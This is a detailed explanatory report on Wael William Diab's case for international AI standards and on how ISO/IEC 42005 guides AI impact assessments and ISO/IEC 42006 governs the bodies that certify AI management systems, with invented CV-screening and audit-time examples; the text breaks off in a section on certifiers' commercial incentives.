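# Wael William Diab on AI impact assessment and certification: ISO/IEC 42005 and 42006

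## Diab, SC 42 and the argument for independent certification

Wael William Diab chairs SC 42, the committee that writes international standards for artificial intelligence. These standards are published sets of agreed requirements or guidance, which companies follow voluntarily unless a law or contract obliges them to. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, which set up SC 42 in 2017. The subcommittee's full name is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

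Diab argues that common standards, and independent checks against them, help organisations adopt AI responsibly. SC 42 published two relevant standards in 2025. According to ISO (2025), ISO/IEC 42005 guides organisations in assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups or society. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the bodies that certify organisations against an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation governs its AI.

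### The chair and the committee

Quality Digest's short profile, *Wael William Diab*, describes Diab's career of more than 25 years with Silicon Valley technology companies, in networking, the internet of things and AI. Diab is now a vice president at Futurewei Technologies, responsible for standardization and strategy in AI and the internet of things, according to *Movers and Shakers* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI is not a neutral source on Diab, because it runs SC 42's secretariat, is Diab's national body, and gave Diab a medal in 2025 for fostering cooperation in IT standards.

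Diab has chaired the committee since it began and remains chair as of December 2026. ANSI's notice of 4 September names Diab as chair, and ISO's committee page lists the term as running to the end of 2027.

Diab has chaired SC 42 for nine years, but other people draft its texts and countries vote on them. Each country takes part through its national standards body and has one vote, as Diab (2024) explained in *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*, a set of slides for the European standards institute ETSI. Some national bodies join as participating members, which must vote, and others join as observers.

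Working groups draft the standards. Speaker biographies from a June 2023 workshop, ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 12 and 14 June*, list some of the people responsible. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft Ireland edited 42001, and Peter Deussen, Microsoft's standards officer for Germany, edited the impact assessment standard. Susanne Kuch of DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, led the project on certifiers. Employees of one large AI developer therefore edited two of the three documents. This is not scandalous, since companies routinely lend staff to standards committees, but it is relevant to a programme that promises independent checks.

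SC 42 planned for certification from early on. According to the meeting record kept by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), it set up an advisory group on a management system standard in October 2019 and approved the 42001 project a year later. In April 2022 it agreed to put the impact assessment project to a ballot. It agreed to do the same for the project on certifiers that autumn, more than a year before 42001 appeared in December 2023.

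The committee has grown a lot in the meantime. Diab recalled a start with two projects and "just under a dozen" participating national bodies in an interview, ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022). In December 2020 ISO listed 47 members, counting observers, and ANSI put the figure at 52 two years later. Diab's slides gave 64 in February 2024. By September 2025 there were 75, of which 49 were participating members, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). (ANSI's 2026 notice mentions "more than 50", but that counts participating members only, so it is not a drop.)

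Membership overstates involvement, though. The hosts of the April 2026 plenary in Singapore expected a little over 35 national bodies (EnterpriseSG, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026), about half the membership.

### Who checks whom

Diab's argument uses terms from conformity assessment, the practice of showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. If a company that sells software for screening job applicants checks its own work and declares it sound, that is first-party assessment. If a bank that wants to buy the software sends its own people to check it, that is second-party assessment. In third-party assessment, a body independent of both seller and buyer does the checking. IEC (2025) classes the certification of AI management systems as a third-party activity.

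An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and processes by which an organisation governs the AI it provides, develops or uses. A certification body audits this system and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. But the organisation normally pays for its own audit, which gives the certifier some reason to be lenient. An accreditation body therefore examines the certifier and formally recognises it as competent and impartial.

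42006 matters most at this link. A catalogue entry for the final draft, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025), notes that the document can supply the criteria for accreditation. India's accreditation board, NABCB, already uses it that way. Its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) checks a certifier's documents against each clause of the standard, including which training courses a certifier may teach without a conflict of interest.

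Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another and sign recognition arrangements, so that a buyer in Brazil can trust a certificate issued under an Indian accreditor. The International Accreditation Forum long ran the worldwide arrangement for management system certificates, and its successor appears to be Global ACI. On consecutive days in June 2026, at events marking 40 years of accreditation in Singapore, two ministers greeted Global ACI's chairman, Brahim Houla, directly after the presidents of ISO and IEC (Gan, 2026, *Speech By Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong*; Fu, 2026, *Speech by Minister-in-charge of Trade Relations Grace Fu*).

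ISO publishes and sells standards but does not certify anyone, so it is outside this chain. When a company advertises itself as "ISO-certified", it means that a certification body has certified it against an ISO standard. The next questions are which body certified it and who accredited that body.

Independent certification requires a standard that an auditor can hold a company to, which for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. PHCPPros, a trade publication, describes it as meant for organizations of all kinds. The standard sets requirements for the management system and lists controls, meaning specific safeguards and practices. The company being certified writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it applies, the ones it leaves out, and the reasons. Two certified companies can therefore use quite different controls. The certificate covers how the organization manages its AI and does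 not establish that any particular model is accurate or safe.

### How the argument runs

Diab starts from how widely AI has spread. In the 2024 slides, Diab explains that AI was used for very large or very specialised problems until machine learning brought it into ordinary business. The examples are systems that help clinicians make decisions, robots that work next to people in factories, and fraud detection with fewer false alarms. As the uses multiply, more people have a legitimate interest in the rules. In the ANSI interview, Diab mentions regulators, ethicists and lawyers alongside engineers, and says that even technologists from neighbouring fields misunderstand each other, so everyone first needs a shared vocabulary. SC 42 had just published one, ISO/IEC 22989.

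The next step is to make the standards "horizontal", meaning they apply across sectors. A committee on health informatics or banking knows its own field better than SC 42 does, but it shouldn't have to invent its own definition of machine learning. Diab calls this the ecosystem approach. In the slides' diagram of it, requirements come from application domains, regulators, business and society. SC 42 translates them into technical requirements, frameworks and guidance, which sector committees, open-source projects and companies then build on.

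The management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, comes next and makes certification possible. The slides give two reasons for it. The technical reason is that a machine learning system may produce different results depending on its training data, so the organisation has to manage the choice of data as an extra process. The other is that customers may not trust the company behind the product and want some assurance that it has considered issues such as fairness and accountability. With a management system standard, an auditor can examine how the organisation handles both. The organisation can check itself against its own objectives, or a trusted third party can check it and issue a certificate. Individual sectors can extend the standard, and Diab expects the resulting audits to broaden adoption.

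Certification addresses concerns about trust better than concerns about data. An auditor can establish that a company has a procedure for choosing training data and follows it, but only testing can show whether the resulting model works on the patients of a particular hospital. The slides claim only "auditability of the process". SC 42 has separate projects on testing AI systems, but a buyer who sees only a certificate might overlook the need for testing.

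The most important claim for certification is that audits raise confidence and confidence raises adoption, yet Diab offers the least evidence for it. The figures in the slides are market forecasts from the research firm IDC that 75% of enterprise applications will use AI and that the market will pass $500 billion by 2024. These suggest that demand was growing strongly before anyone could obtain a 42001 certificate, but they don't show that buyers were holding back because certification was unavailable. The claim may well be true, at least for cautious buyers such as hospitals and banks, but the slides don't test it.

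In the interview with ANSI, Diab said that voluntary international standards reduce fragmentation, which makes it cheaper to set requirements, build systems and verify that the systems meet them. A supplier selling in twenty countries would rather satisfy one set of rules than twenty. The saving depends on countries adopting the common text, and Europe is a difficult case because a separate committee, CEN/CENELEC JTC 21, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The business plan from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists the agreements that govern cooperation with the European bodies among the challenges identified in 2024. A year later, SC 42 reported joint work on many projects and continuing discussions, so the matter doesn't seem settled.

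Diab told ANSI that government bodies, like anyone else, can draw on SC 42's work when they develop guidance. That is hard to dispute. He also made a stronger claim, that the committee's approach "will help ensure that regulatory requirements are addressed". Whether this holds depends on what each law demands, because a legislature can always require something that a voluntary standard leaves out.

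Diab is making a general case for international standards, and independent certification is only one part of it. In the 2022 article, ANSI's introduction says that the management system standard would enable third-party audit, but Diab's own answers mention certification only once, in passing, as an area of continued focus. The 2024 slides list certification and third-party audit last among seven changes in the standards landscape.

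BSI, the British national standards body, pushes the certification point harder, presenting 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also sells certification against 42001, with KPMG Australia among its clients. The warning may still be right, but BSI stands to gain if buyers learn to tell accredited certifiers from the rest.

### Since the two standards came out

The February 2024 slides listed 42005 and 42006 as current work, with a line or two on each. Diab seems to have said little in public about either standard since it was published. Two earlier articles set out Diab's wider views. "Transforming industry and society through beneficial AI" appeared in December 2022 in *RF Quarterly*, a journal for regulatory affairs professionals, and the slides refer readers to it for a fuller account of the ecosystem approach. "Forging a Positive AI Mindset" ran in *Quality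 Digest* in October 2023.

AIQURIS's podcast interview with Diab, *Scaling AI With Global Standards*, is undated, but its reference to more than 70 participating countries places it after the 2024 slides. AIQURIS sells help with assessing AI risks and speeding up deployment, and the episode summary fits that business. The topics include why most AI pilots never reach production and how 42001 gives decision-makers and end users the confidence to deploy. The argument about confidence is the same as in 2024, and the summary doesn't mention 42005 or 42006. Diab also gave a keynote in Singapore on 21 April 2026, at an AI testing and assurance event that drew more than 250 people (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Assurance Exchange*, 2026).

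The committee has said more on this than its chair. Its 2025 business plan presents 42006 as a way to make audits consistent and credible, so that customers can have confidence in certified organisations. Much of the plan's general reasoning, including the line on certification and third-party audit, matches Diab's slides almost word for word, but the plan is a committee document, not a personal statement by Diab.

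The plan also reports a joint working group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. SC 42 had backed the idea at its October 2024 meeting in Versailles, as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) show. The group deals with conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, whereas 42001 certification covers only the organisation behind them. If the group produces a workable framework, certifiers could eventually assess the AI itself.

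## ISO/IEC 42005: assessing how an AI system affects people

National bodies voted on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 between 19 February and 16 April 2025, according to the cover page of ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025). IEC (2025) lists 28 May as the publication date. Britain and Australia then adopted the text as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) and Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025).

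The standard is 39 pages long and covers when to carry out an impact assessment, how to run one and what to write down. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it, so a software supplier and the hospital that buys from it might each do their own assessment of the same system. ISO says the work should start at design and continue after release.

### What counts as an impact assessment

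The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, which has the same clause headings as the published edition, defines an AI system impact assessment as a formal, documented process in which an organisation considers how AI affects individuals, groups and societies. Requiring an organisation to "consider" these effects sets a fairly low bar, because a company that identifies a serious harm, writes it down and launches anyway has still carried out an assessment under this definition.

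Three other definitions help an organisation decide how much attention to give a system. A use is sensitive if it can have a significant adverse impact on people or society, and restricted if laws, contracts or the organisation's own policies constrain it. A use can be both. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can follow from the predictable behaviour of intended users. For example, a recruiter might trust a ranking of applicants so completely that they never read the applications in the bottom half. A hacker's attack falls outside the definition because hackers are not intended users.

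Microsoft uses much the same vocabulary internally. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, it counts effects on life opportunities, physical safety and human rights as sensitive. Its impact assessment template has a heading, "Geographic areas and languages", that reappears almost word for word in 42005. Microsoft's Peter Deussen edited 42005, so some influence is plausible. Microsoft is stricter than the standard about how often systems are reviewed. It tells its teams to review them against its definitions of sensitive and restricted uses at least once a year, whereas 42005 lets each organisation choose how often to do so.

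### From triage to monitoring

An organisation starts by deciding when it will carry out assessments, taking into account the law, its contracts, its customers' expectations and how risky the system is. It may decide to assess only "high-risk" systems, in which case ISO/IEC expect it to write down what it means by high-risk and what triggers an assessment. It can use a shorter version of the assessment to find out which systems need the full one.

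The organisation then sets the scope, which can be a whole system or a single component that users interact with. It describes its own role, for example as a provider of data or of a finished product. If several AI systems are connected, it considers whether to assess them together.

Next it allocates responsibilities for finding staff and money, reporting the results to management, and coordinating with people who can contribute. The examples of contributors are mostly insiders, such as researchers, marketing staff, security teams and lawyers, but also include labour representatives.

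The organisation then sets thresholds, using criteria for sensitive and restricted uses and scales for the seriousness of an impact. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists legal requirements, stakeholder expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art as the basis for these criteria and scales. If a use crosses a threshold, the organisation should document what happens next, such as an additional review or a decision by someone more senior.

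CMS describes an assessment by a team of legal, technical, ethical and business experts, who consult the people affected, including vulnerable groups. The team then analyses how large and how likely each impact is, and how one objective affects another. For instance, testing a tool for racial bias may mean collecting data on people's race, which reduces their privacy.

The organisation records the results and decides how to report them internally and externally while protecting sensitive information. Its approval procedure specifies who signs off and when someone external should validate the assessment. After approval, it monitors the system and reviews the assessment periodically.

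CMS often write that organisations "must" do these things, which is too strong. The draft's verb is "should", and in places only "should consider". That weaker form applies even to reassessment, which the organisation should consider when any of these change:

- the intended use of the system, or its users
- customers' expectations
- the system itself, including its data, type, complexity or performance
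- the environment in which it operates
- the wider context, meaning legal requirements, contracts, internal policies, interested parties, and the places and sectors where the organisation works or expects to work

The organisation should reassess before making the change. It can do this for a planned launch, but if a model becomes less accurate because its users have changed, the organisation can only find out through monitoring.

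### The written record

About half of the standard's main text covers what the assessment should document. The right-hand column of the table gives example entries for an invented supermarket chain that wants to use a tool to screen CVs.

| Part of the record | What it covers | Illustration: a CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| System | Description, capabilities, purpose, intended and unintended uses | Ranks applicants for shop jobs; not for promotions or dismissals |
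| Data | Information about the data and its quality | Six years of CVs and hiring decisions; few applicants over 55 |
| Algorithms and models | Those in use, and how someone developed them | A supplier's language model, adjusted on the chain's own data |
| Deployment setting | Places, languages, complexity and constraints | One country and one language |
| Affected parties | People directly affected, and others with an interest | Applicants; also recruiters, the union and the supplier |
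| Benefits and harms | Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts | Faster replies; low rankings for people with career gaps |
| Failures and misuse | What happens when the system breaks or users misapply it | Tool misreads unusual layouts; recruiters ignore low-ranked CVs |
| Measures | Steps to address the harms and benefits | Bias tests, second readings, a route for complaints |

One heading in an earlier draft referred to "potential" impacts, which the published edition changed to "reasonably foreseeable" impacts. The change seems sensible, since nobody could document every conceivable effect of an AI system, but it also lets an organisation argue that it could not have foreseen a particular harm.

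An organisation can often fill in the technical rows from files it already has. The rows on harms and misuse take new work, and developers tend to neglect that kind of documentation. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of model cards, the standard descriptions that developers attach to models they share on Hugging Face. The study found that developers often completed the training details but neglected environmental impacts and evaluations.

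Other researchers have begun to use the standard's list of topics. *Impact Matters!* (2026) sets out a method for auditing AI projects for sustainability and public interest, and draws on 42005's treatment of purpose, misuse, affected parties and technical information.

### An illustration: screening CVs in two countries

The invented supermarket chain receives 60,000 applications a year. Its triage form has a question about whether a system influences who gets a job. The CV tool does, so it needs a full assessment.

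The chain decides that the assessment will cover the ranking model and the screen recruiters see. It describes itself as a user of AI and the supplier as the provider. The supplier has most of the information about how it trained the model, so the contract may need to give the chain access to it.

The head of recruitment leads the assessment. An analyst runs the tests, a lawyer checks employment law and a union representative joins the reviews. Under the chain's thresholds, ranking applicants is a sensitive use, and rejecting them automatically is a restricted use because company policy requires a recruiter to make every decision.

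The analyst runs last year's CVs through the tool and finds that it ranks people with career gaps near the bottom. Many of them are women who took time off to raise children. The team rates this harm as likely and serious, and weighs it against the benefit of applicants hearing back in four days instead of three weeks. The supplier removes career gaps from the model's inputs. Because a model can often infer a gap from job dates, the analyst tests again and finds that the rankings have improved.

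The team records all of this and sends it to the personnel director, who approves a six-month trial on two conditions. Each month, a second recruiter who cannot see the rankings must read a random sample of rejected CVs. The analyst must also compare the results for different groups of applicants every quarter.

A year later, the chain opens shops in a second country and wants to use the tool there. It should reassess the tool before the launch because the location, law, language and applicants are all different. Applicants there may attach photographs or give their date of birth, and the analyst has never tested the tool with either. The chain can reuse much of its description of the system, but it has to rewrite the parts on data, deployment setting, affected parties and harms.

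### Impact on people and risk to the organisation

The second country also illustrates the difference between impact and risk. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025) proposes a framework for scoring AI risks in different jurisdictions. In its example, bias in a hiring tool might score as high-impact where the law forbids discrimination and lower where discrimination is unregulated.

This makes sense as a measure of the employer's legal exposure, but not of the impact on people. A qualified applicant who loses a job because of a biased ranking is no better off in a country without a discrimination law, and may be worse off because they can't go to court.

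Deussen (2022), in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*, a talk on SC 42's guidance for managing AI risk, presented the question "What is at risk?" alongside a spectrum of definitions of risk. In an organisational risk assessment, the answer is the organisation's own objectives, so the supermarket chain would count lawsuits, bad publicity and a wasted licence fee. In an impact assessment, the applicants' losses count whether or not they harm the chain.

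In *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, the trade association techUK draws the distinction differently, saying that impact assessment is about identifying foreseeable impacts, while risk assessment focuses on strategies for mitigating them. That doesn't quite fit ISO/IEC 42005, because the record of an impact assessment also has a part on measures. It is clearer to distinguish the two assessments by whose losses they count.

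The two assessments still inform each other, and two of the standard's five annexes explain how. Annex A maps the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 onto the steps and documents of an impact assessment. Annex B similarly covers ISO/IEC 23894, showing where knowledge of impacts enters wider risk management. techUK observes that impact assessments are hard to tie to commercial need, and that firms keen to make a profit often misunderstand or fear human rights. Connecting impacts to company risk can help, because a finance director who is unmoved by harm to applicants may still pay to avoid a lawsuit.

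Annex D covers other assessments that an organisation may already carry out, including those on privacy, human rights, security and the environment, with guides for coordinating them and finding overlaps. For example, the supermarket chain's privacy assessment should already describe the personal data in the CVs, so the team can reuse that description. But a privacy assessment might not cover whether the ranking is fair. Annex C contains a taxonomy of harms and benefits, which BSI says covers factors such as fairness, reliability, safety and privacy. Annex E contains a template for the whole record.

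SC 42's experts have also looked for links with engineering. Deussen and Riccardo Mariani, Nvidia's vice president of industry safety, gave a talk called "Impact Assessment – Linking the AI Management Systems to Functional Safety", listed in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 03 and 04 June*. Functional safety aims to ensure that a malfunction, for instance in a car's braking electronics, does not injure anyone. The link matters little for a CV tool, but for a driver-assistance system the part of the record on failures and misuse would overlap heavily with a safety engineer's hazard analysis. CMS's list of the assessments in Annex D does not include functional safety, so a carmaker would probably have to make that connection itself.

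### When the organisation assesses itself

Organisations cannot be certified to ISO/IEC 42005 because it contains guidance, not requirements, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains. The obligation to carry out impact assessments comes from ISO/IEC 42001, which applies to organisations that want a certificate for their AI management system, and 42005 provides guidance on how to do them. There is some room for interpretation about which systems need an assessment, since *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the requirement as applying to those with high potential impact.

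One objection is that the organisation assesses its own system, decides what counts as sensitive or high-risk, and need not publish the result. A company that wants to launch a product has an incentive to set its thresholds high and judge the harms to be small. If the supermarket chain had limited "high-risk" to systems that can cause physical injury, its CV tool would not have gone on from triage to a full assessment.

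One reply is that the standard has to suit a hospital, a bank and a ten-person software firm, and fixed thresholds would fit some of them badly. This is a fair reason to let organisations set the details, but it doesn't explain why a few uses, such as hiring, couldn't always require a full assessment. The EU's AI Act works that way. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, De Santis and Esposito contrast the Act, which lists categories of system that are high-risk by law, with 42005, which has no predefined classes.

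The other reply is that an auditor can examine the assessment when the organisation seeks certification under 42001. The auditor can catch carelessness by asking to see the triage criteria, finding out who signed off, and noticing that nobody has updated the assessment since the system moved to a new country. An auditor could also ask why a tool that decides who gets an interview was not classified as a sensitive use. ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what auditors must know about impact assessment.

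But the auditor has little basis for judging the content of an assessment. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that 42001 requires impact assessment without listing categories of risk. A thin assessment might well pass if it follows the organisation's own procedure. Organisations that never seek a certificate don't face even this limited check.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights before the first use of certain high-risk systems. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this duty falls on public bodies and on private organisations that score people for credit or insurance. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that public bodies must also publish the assessment as part of their EU registration. A private supermarket chain screening CVs is in neither group,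 so 42005 could prompt an assessment that Article 27 would not require, although the chain may have other duties under the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers 42005 closer in spirit than 42001 to the EU's concern with fundamental rights, but leaves open whether it is a useful bridge between the two.

There is little evidence of how 42005 works in practice. De Santis and Esposito combined it with the EU rights assessment and tried the combined assessment on an anonymised hospital system that warns clinicians when patients may deteriorate. They found that staff had consulted clinicians but not patients, and that clinicians had no way to record why they overrode a recommendation. In simulated emergencies with a high workload, clinicians also took too long to respond to the system's recommendations. A review of documents alone would probably have missed this delay.

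The study is less informative about 42005 than its abstract suggests. It attributes requirements to clauses 8, 9 and 10, but the contents list in the published edition ends at clause 6, followed by the annexes. The numbering it uses looks like that of a management system standard such as 42001. The findings about the hospital system may be sound, but the study did not test 42005 as published.

On balance, the objection is right about outsiders. A customer or job applicant who hears that a company "follows ISO/IEC 42005" learns almost nothing about where the company set its thresholds or what it found. But the standard looks useful for a company that wants to discover harms, and such a company benefits from being able to adapt it.

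Publishing a short summary would help. Bogucka and colleagues, most of them at Nokia Bell Labs, designed a card that presents an AI system's uses, risks, benefits and safeguards in plain language. They gave 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public, either the card or a full assessment report and asked them to write an email for or against a proposed system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This weakens the excuse that the public couldn't understand an impact assessment, though the experiment didn't test whether companies would fill in such a card honestly.

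## ISO/IEC 42006: rules for the bodies that certify

ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the certification bodies whose auditors review impact assessments. According to iTeh Standards, national bodies voted on its final draft during the same weeks as the vote on ISO/IEC 42005. ISO (2025) published the 31-page standard that July.

ISO/IEC 42006 supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for certifiers of management systems, whether for quality, the environment or information security. 17021-1 already requires a two-stage audit, yearly visits and a decision by people who did not audit the client. 42006 refers certifiers back to it on appeals, complaints and several other matters. The new material in 42006 mostly concerns auditors' knowledge, the length of audits, consulting, insurance, confidential information and the wording of the certificate. IEC specifies that the reference is to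 the 2015 edition of 17021-1, so a later edition would not apply automatically.

The Indian accreditation board NABCB places clauses from both standards side by side in its form for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

Japan also adopted ISO/IEC 42006, without technical changes, on 20 August 2026 as the Japanese Standards Association's *JIS Q 42006:2026* (2026). A European edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), was open for public comment from 11 August to 10 October.

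### One audit, from application to renewal

Another invented example is the software company that supplies the supermarket chain's CV-screening tool. Thirty of its people work on the tool, which it sells in two countries, and its customers have started asking for a 42001 certificate.

The supplier applies to a certifier, describing the scope it wants, its sites, the work it outsources and any consultants who helped it prepare. The certifier checks that it has people competent to do the audit, and must give reasons if it declines. 42006 adds a check on the scope, which must include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. For example, the supplier could not leave out the preparation of its training data because the records are poorly kept. If another company runs the supplier's servers, the supplier's risk assessment must cover that arrangement too.

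Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the supplier will withhold any confidential material, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit properly without that material. If it can't, it must tell the supplier that the audit will not go ahead until the supplier arranges access.

No clause requires auditors to read source code, which seems reasonable because they are auditing a management system, not the software. However, if the supplier refused to show any bias test results, an auditor could confirm that a testing procedure exists but not that anyone follows it.

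In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system. They read the documents that 42001 requires, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the supplier is ready for the main audit. This visit usually lasts two days, according to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certifier. The auditors write a report of their findings, which the certifier reviews before going on to the main audit.

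In stage 2, the auditors check whether the supplier does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch processes and read a sample of records. For the CV tool, they might pick three releases and ask for the bias tests for each one. When they find a failure to meet a requirement (a nonconformity), they record the evidence but may not suggest the cause or the remedy. The supplier must correct any major nonconformity before it can get a certificate, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months, it must repeat stage 2.

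People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. Someone with the same qualifications as an auditor must also review the audit report. The person who makes the final decision can be more of a generalist if a different employee does the review.

The certificate lasts up to three years. It identifies the version of the statement of applicability that the audit covered, so a customer can ask the supplier for the right one. It must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The supplier may advertise that it has a certified AI management system, and name the certifier, but it may not put the certifier's mark on the CV tool. A product can get a label through a separate certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, and IEC explain that such a scheme can use a 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice.

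The certifier must carry out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, with the first due within 12 months of the certification decision. These audits cover complaints, changes, and what the client did about earlier nonconformities. But if a product is built on a language model, the supplier could replace the model several times between audits.

For high-risk and sensitive AI systems, ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier and client to agree on additional surveillance, which can include indicators that show when something relevant about the system has changed. The rule is in an annex on audit time, and JSA's *JIS Q 42006*, a draft of the Japanese edition, contains the full annex. If an indicator shows a change, the certifier assesses whether to take another look. How useful this is depends largely on which indicators they choose. A change of underlying model would be a useful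 indicator, while a rise in complaints from rejected applicants would probably come too late.

In the third year, before the certificate expires, the certifier audits the whole system again. It may have to repeat stage 1 if the company, its management system or the law has changed significantly.

### Calculating the length of the audit

ISO/IEC 42006 has binding rules for calculating the minimum audit time, because clients pay for that time and so have a reason to want less of it. The minimum is expressed in auditor days of eight hours. The calculation starts with the number of people under the client's control who are involved in the AI life cycle. Contract staff count, and part-timers count in proportion to their hours, but external service providers do not count.

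Sensiba, a firm that offers help planning 42001 audits, publishes an English version of the table of base times for up to 175 people. Its figures match those in the Japanese draft, but its guidance differs. Sensiba tells clients to include third-party vendors in the headcount, which conflicts with the rule on external providers. It also puts AI developers with AI providers in the column with shorter base times, where the Japanese text lists only providers.

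For a client with 26 to 45 people in AI roles, the base time is:

- 8.5 days for an AI producer
- 6 days for an AI provider or an AI user
- 11.5 days for a client with several roles

The supplier is a producer with 30 people, so its base is 8.5 days. If it also used the tool to hire its own staff, it would have two roles and its base would be 11.5 days. The supermarket chain is only a user, so with 30 people in AI roles its base would be 6 days.

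A certifier may not use the base time alone. It has to take account of five factors: how many regulatory frameworks apply, how many AI systems are in scope, how many of those are high-risk or sensitive, how many third-party contracts there are, and how many controls the statement of applicability lists. A further annex suggests how many days to add for each. This annex is guidance, so certifiers can use another method if they document it. With some invented details, the supplier's calculation looks like this:

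| Factor | The supplier's situation | Auditor days |
|---|---|---|
| Base time | AI producer with 30 people | 8.5 |
| Regulatory frameworks | Two, one more than the base time covers | 1.0 |
| AI systems | One | 0 |
| High-risk or sensitive systems | The CV tool, from a suggested range of 0.5 to 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Third-party contracts | Seven, two more than the base time covers | 0.2 |
| Controls | Three beyond the list in 42001 | 0.3 |
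| **Total** | | **11.0** |

At least 70% of this time, or 7.7 days, should normally go on the audit itself, and the rest on planning and writing the report. The official term for this audit time is "on-site" time, although auditors can work remotely if the certifier has analysed the risks of doing so. Surveillance should take about a third of the initial time each year, or 3.7 days for the supplier, and recertification at least two thirds, or 7.3 days. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* gives a similar figure for surveillance audits, two to five days or more.

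The least certain figure in the table is the day for high-risk systems. A worked example in the annex describes a company with offices in Australia and Spain that uses AI to track the working hours and efficiency of all 10,500 employees. The calculation adds a day for the second regulatory framework but nothing for the effect on employees' rights, on the grounds that the base time already covers one sensitive purpose and the system is not high-risk. But the EU's AI Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, so the example looks like it allows too little time, at least for the Spanish office. A certifier that also left out this day for the CV tool would arrive at 10 days.

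The annex offers a second method, which scores the client's business and its AI systems and adjusts the base time by between −30% and +100%. If the certifier regards the supplier's business as regulated, the adjustment is between +10% and +50%, which gives 9.4 to 12.8 days. Two certifiers acting in good faith could therefore quote audits of quite different lengths, and the supplier is free to choose the shorter one.

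### Who may audit

Each auditor needs:

- education or training at university level
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work "related to AI systems"
- at least 24 hours of training that includes AI management system audits and how to manage an audit
- at least ten audit days, or three management system audits, within the last five years and under the supervision of a more experienced auditor
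- up-to-date knowledge of AI systems and auditing

The wording leaves unclear whether the year with AI can be one of the four. The earlier audits can cover quality or information security management instead of AI.

Team leaders need more experience. They must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management system audits, and have worked under an AI management system auditor who has done three audits against 42001. Few people could have met that condition when the standard came out, and nobody can gain the experience without a qualified leader's supervision. A temporary rule lets candidates count three information security audits, against ISO/IEC 27001, in place of the three 42001 audits. The rule lasts up to two years after the year of publication. JSA counts those years from the start of 2026, so the rule should expire at the end of 2027.

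Other kinds of knowledge can be spread across the team. Together, its members must know about impact assessment, risk, data quality and bias, and understand machine learning and software development. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. ISO/IEC 42006 lists 42005 among the standards they should be familiar with, and it seems enough for one member to know it well.

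The certifier's planning staff, who choose the team, need to know less. The final draft from iTeh Standards requires them to know about 42001, the law, basic AI concepts and the client's sector, but not the client's products and processes. They could underestimate how specialised an audit is, although the certifier must check the team's competence again before stage 2.

### Keeping audits separate from advice

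Under 17021-1, a certifier may not offer consulting on management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that, for 42001 clients, this ban covers management systems for AI, information security, data protection and risk management. For example, a certifier may not act as a client's external data protection officer. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even if it calls them "assessments".

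The certifier may still point out weaknesses, as long as it does not recommend a specific solution. NSAI, an Irish certifier, tells clients that its auditors identify and discuss gaps during stage 1. An auditor could tell the supplier that it has no procedure for retesting the CV tool after an update, but not which testing software to buy.

People move between consulting and auditing, so 17021-1 also covers past work. The usual safeguard is to keep an auditor who has advised the supplier off that supplier's certification for two years. The same period applies to a certifier that has carried out a client's internal audits.

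42006 bars certifiers from outsourcing any of their work on 42001 certification, whereas the general rules in 17021-1 allow some outsourcing under certain conditions. Hiring an individual on contract does not count as outsourcing, even if that person works for another company. A certifier that is short of AI specialists can therefore bring in a freelancer for the supplier's audit, but it can't hand the job to a specialist firm.

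### Paying clients and inexperienced auditors

The supplier chooses and pays its certifier, and can switch if it finds the audit too demanding. Whatever the rules about consulting, a certifier that refuses many certificates may lose business to one that refuses fewer.

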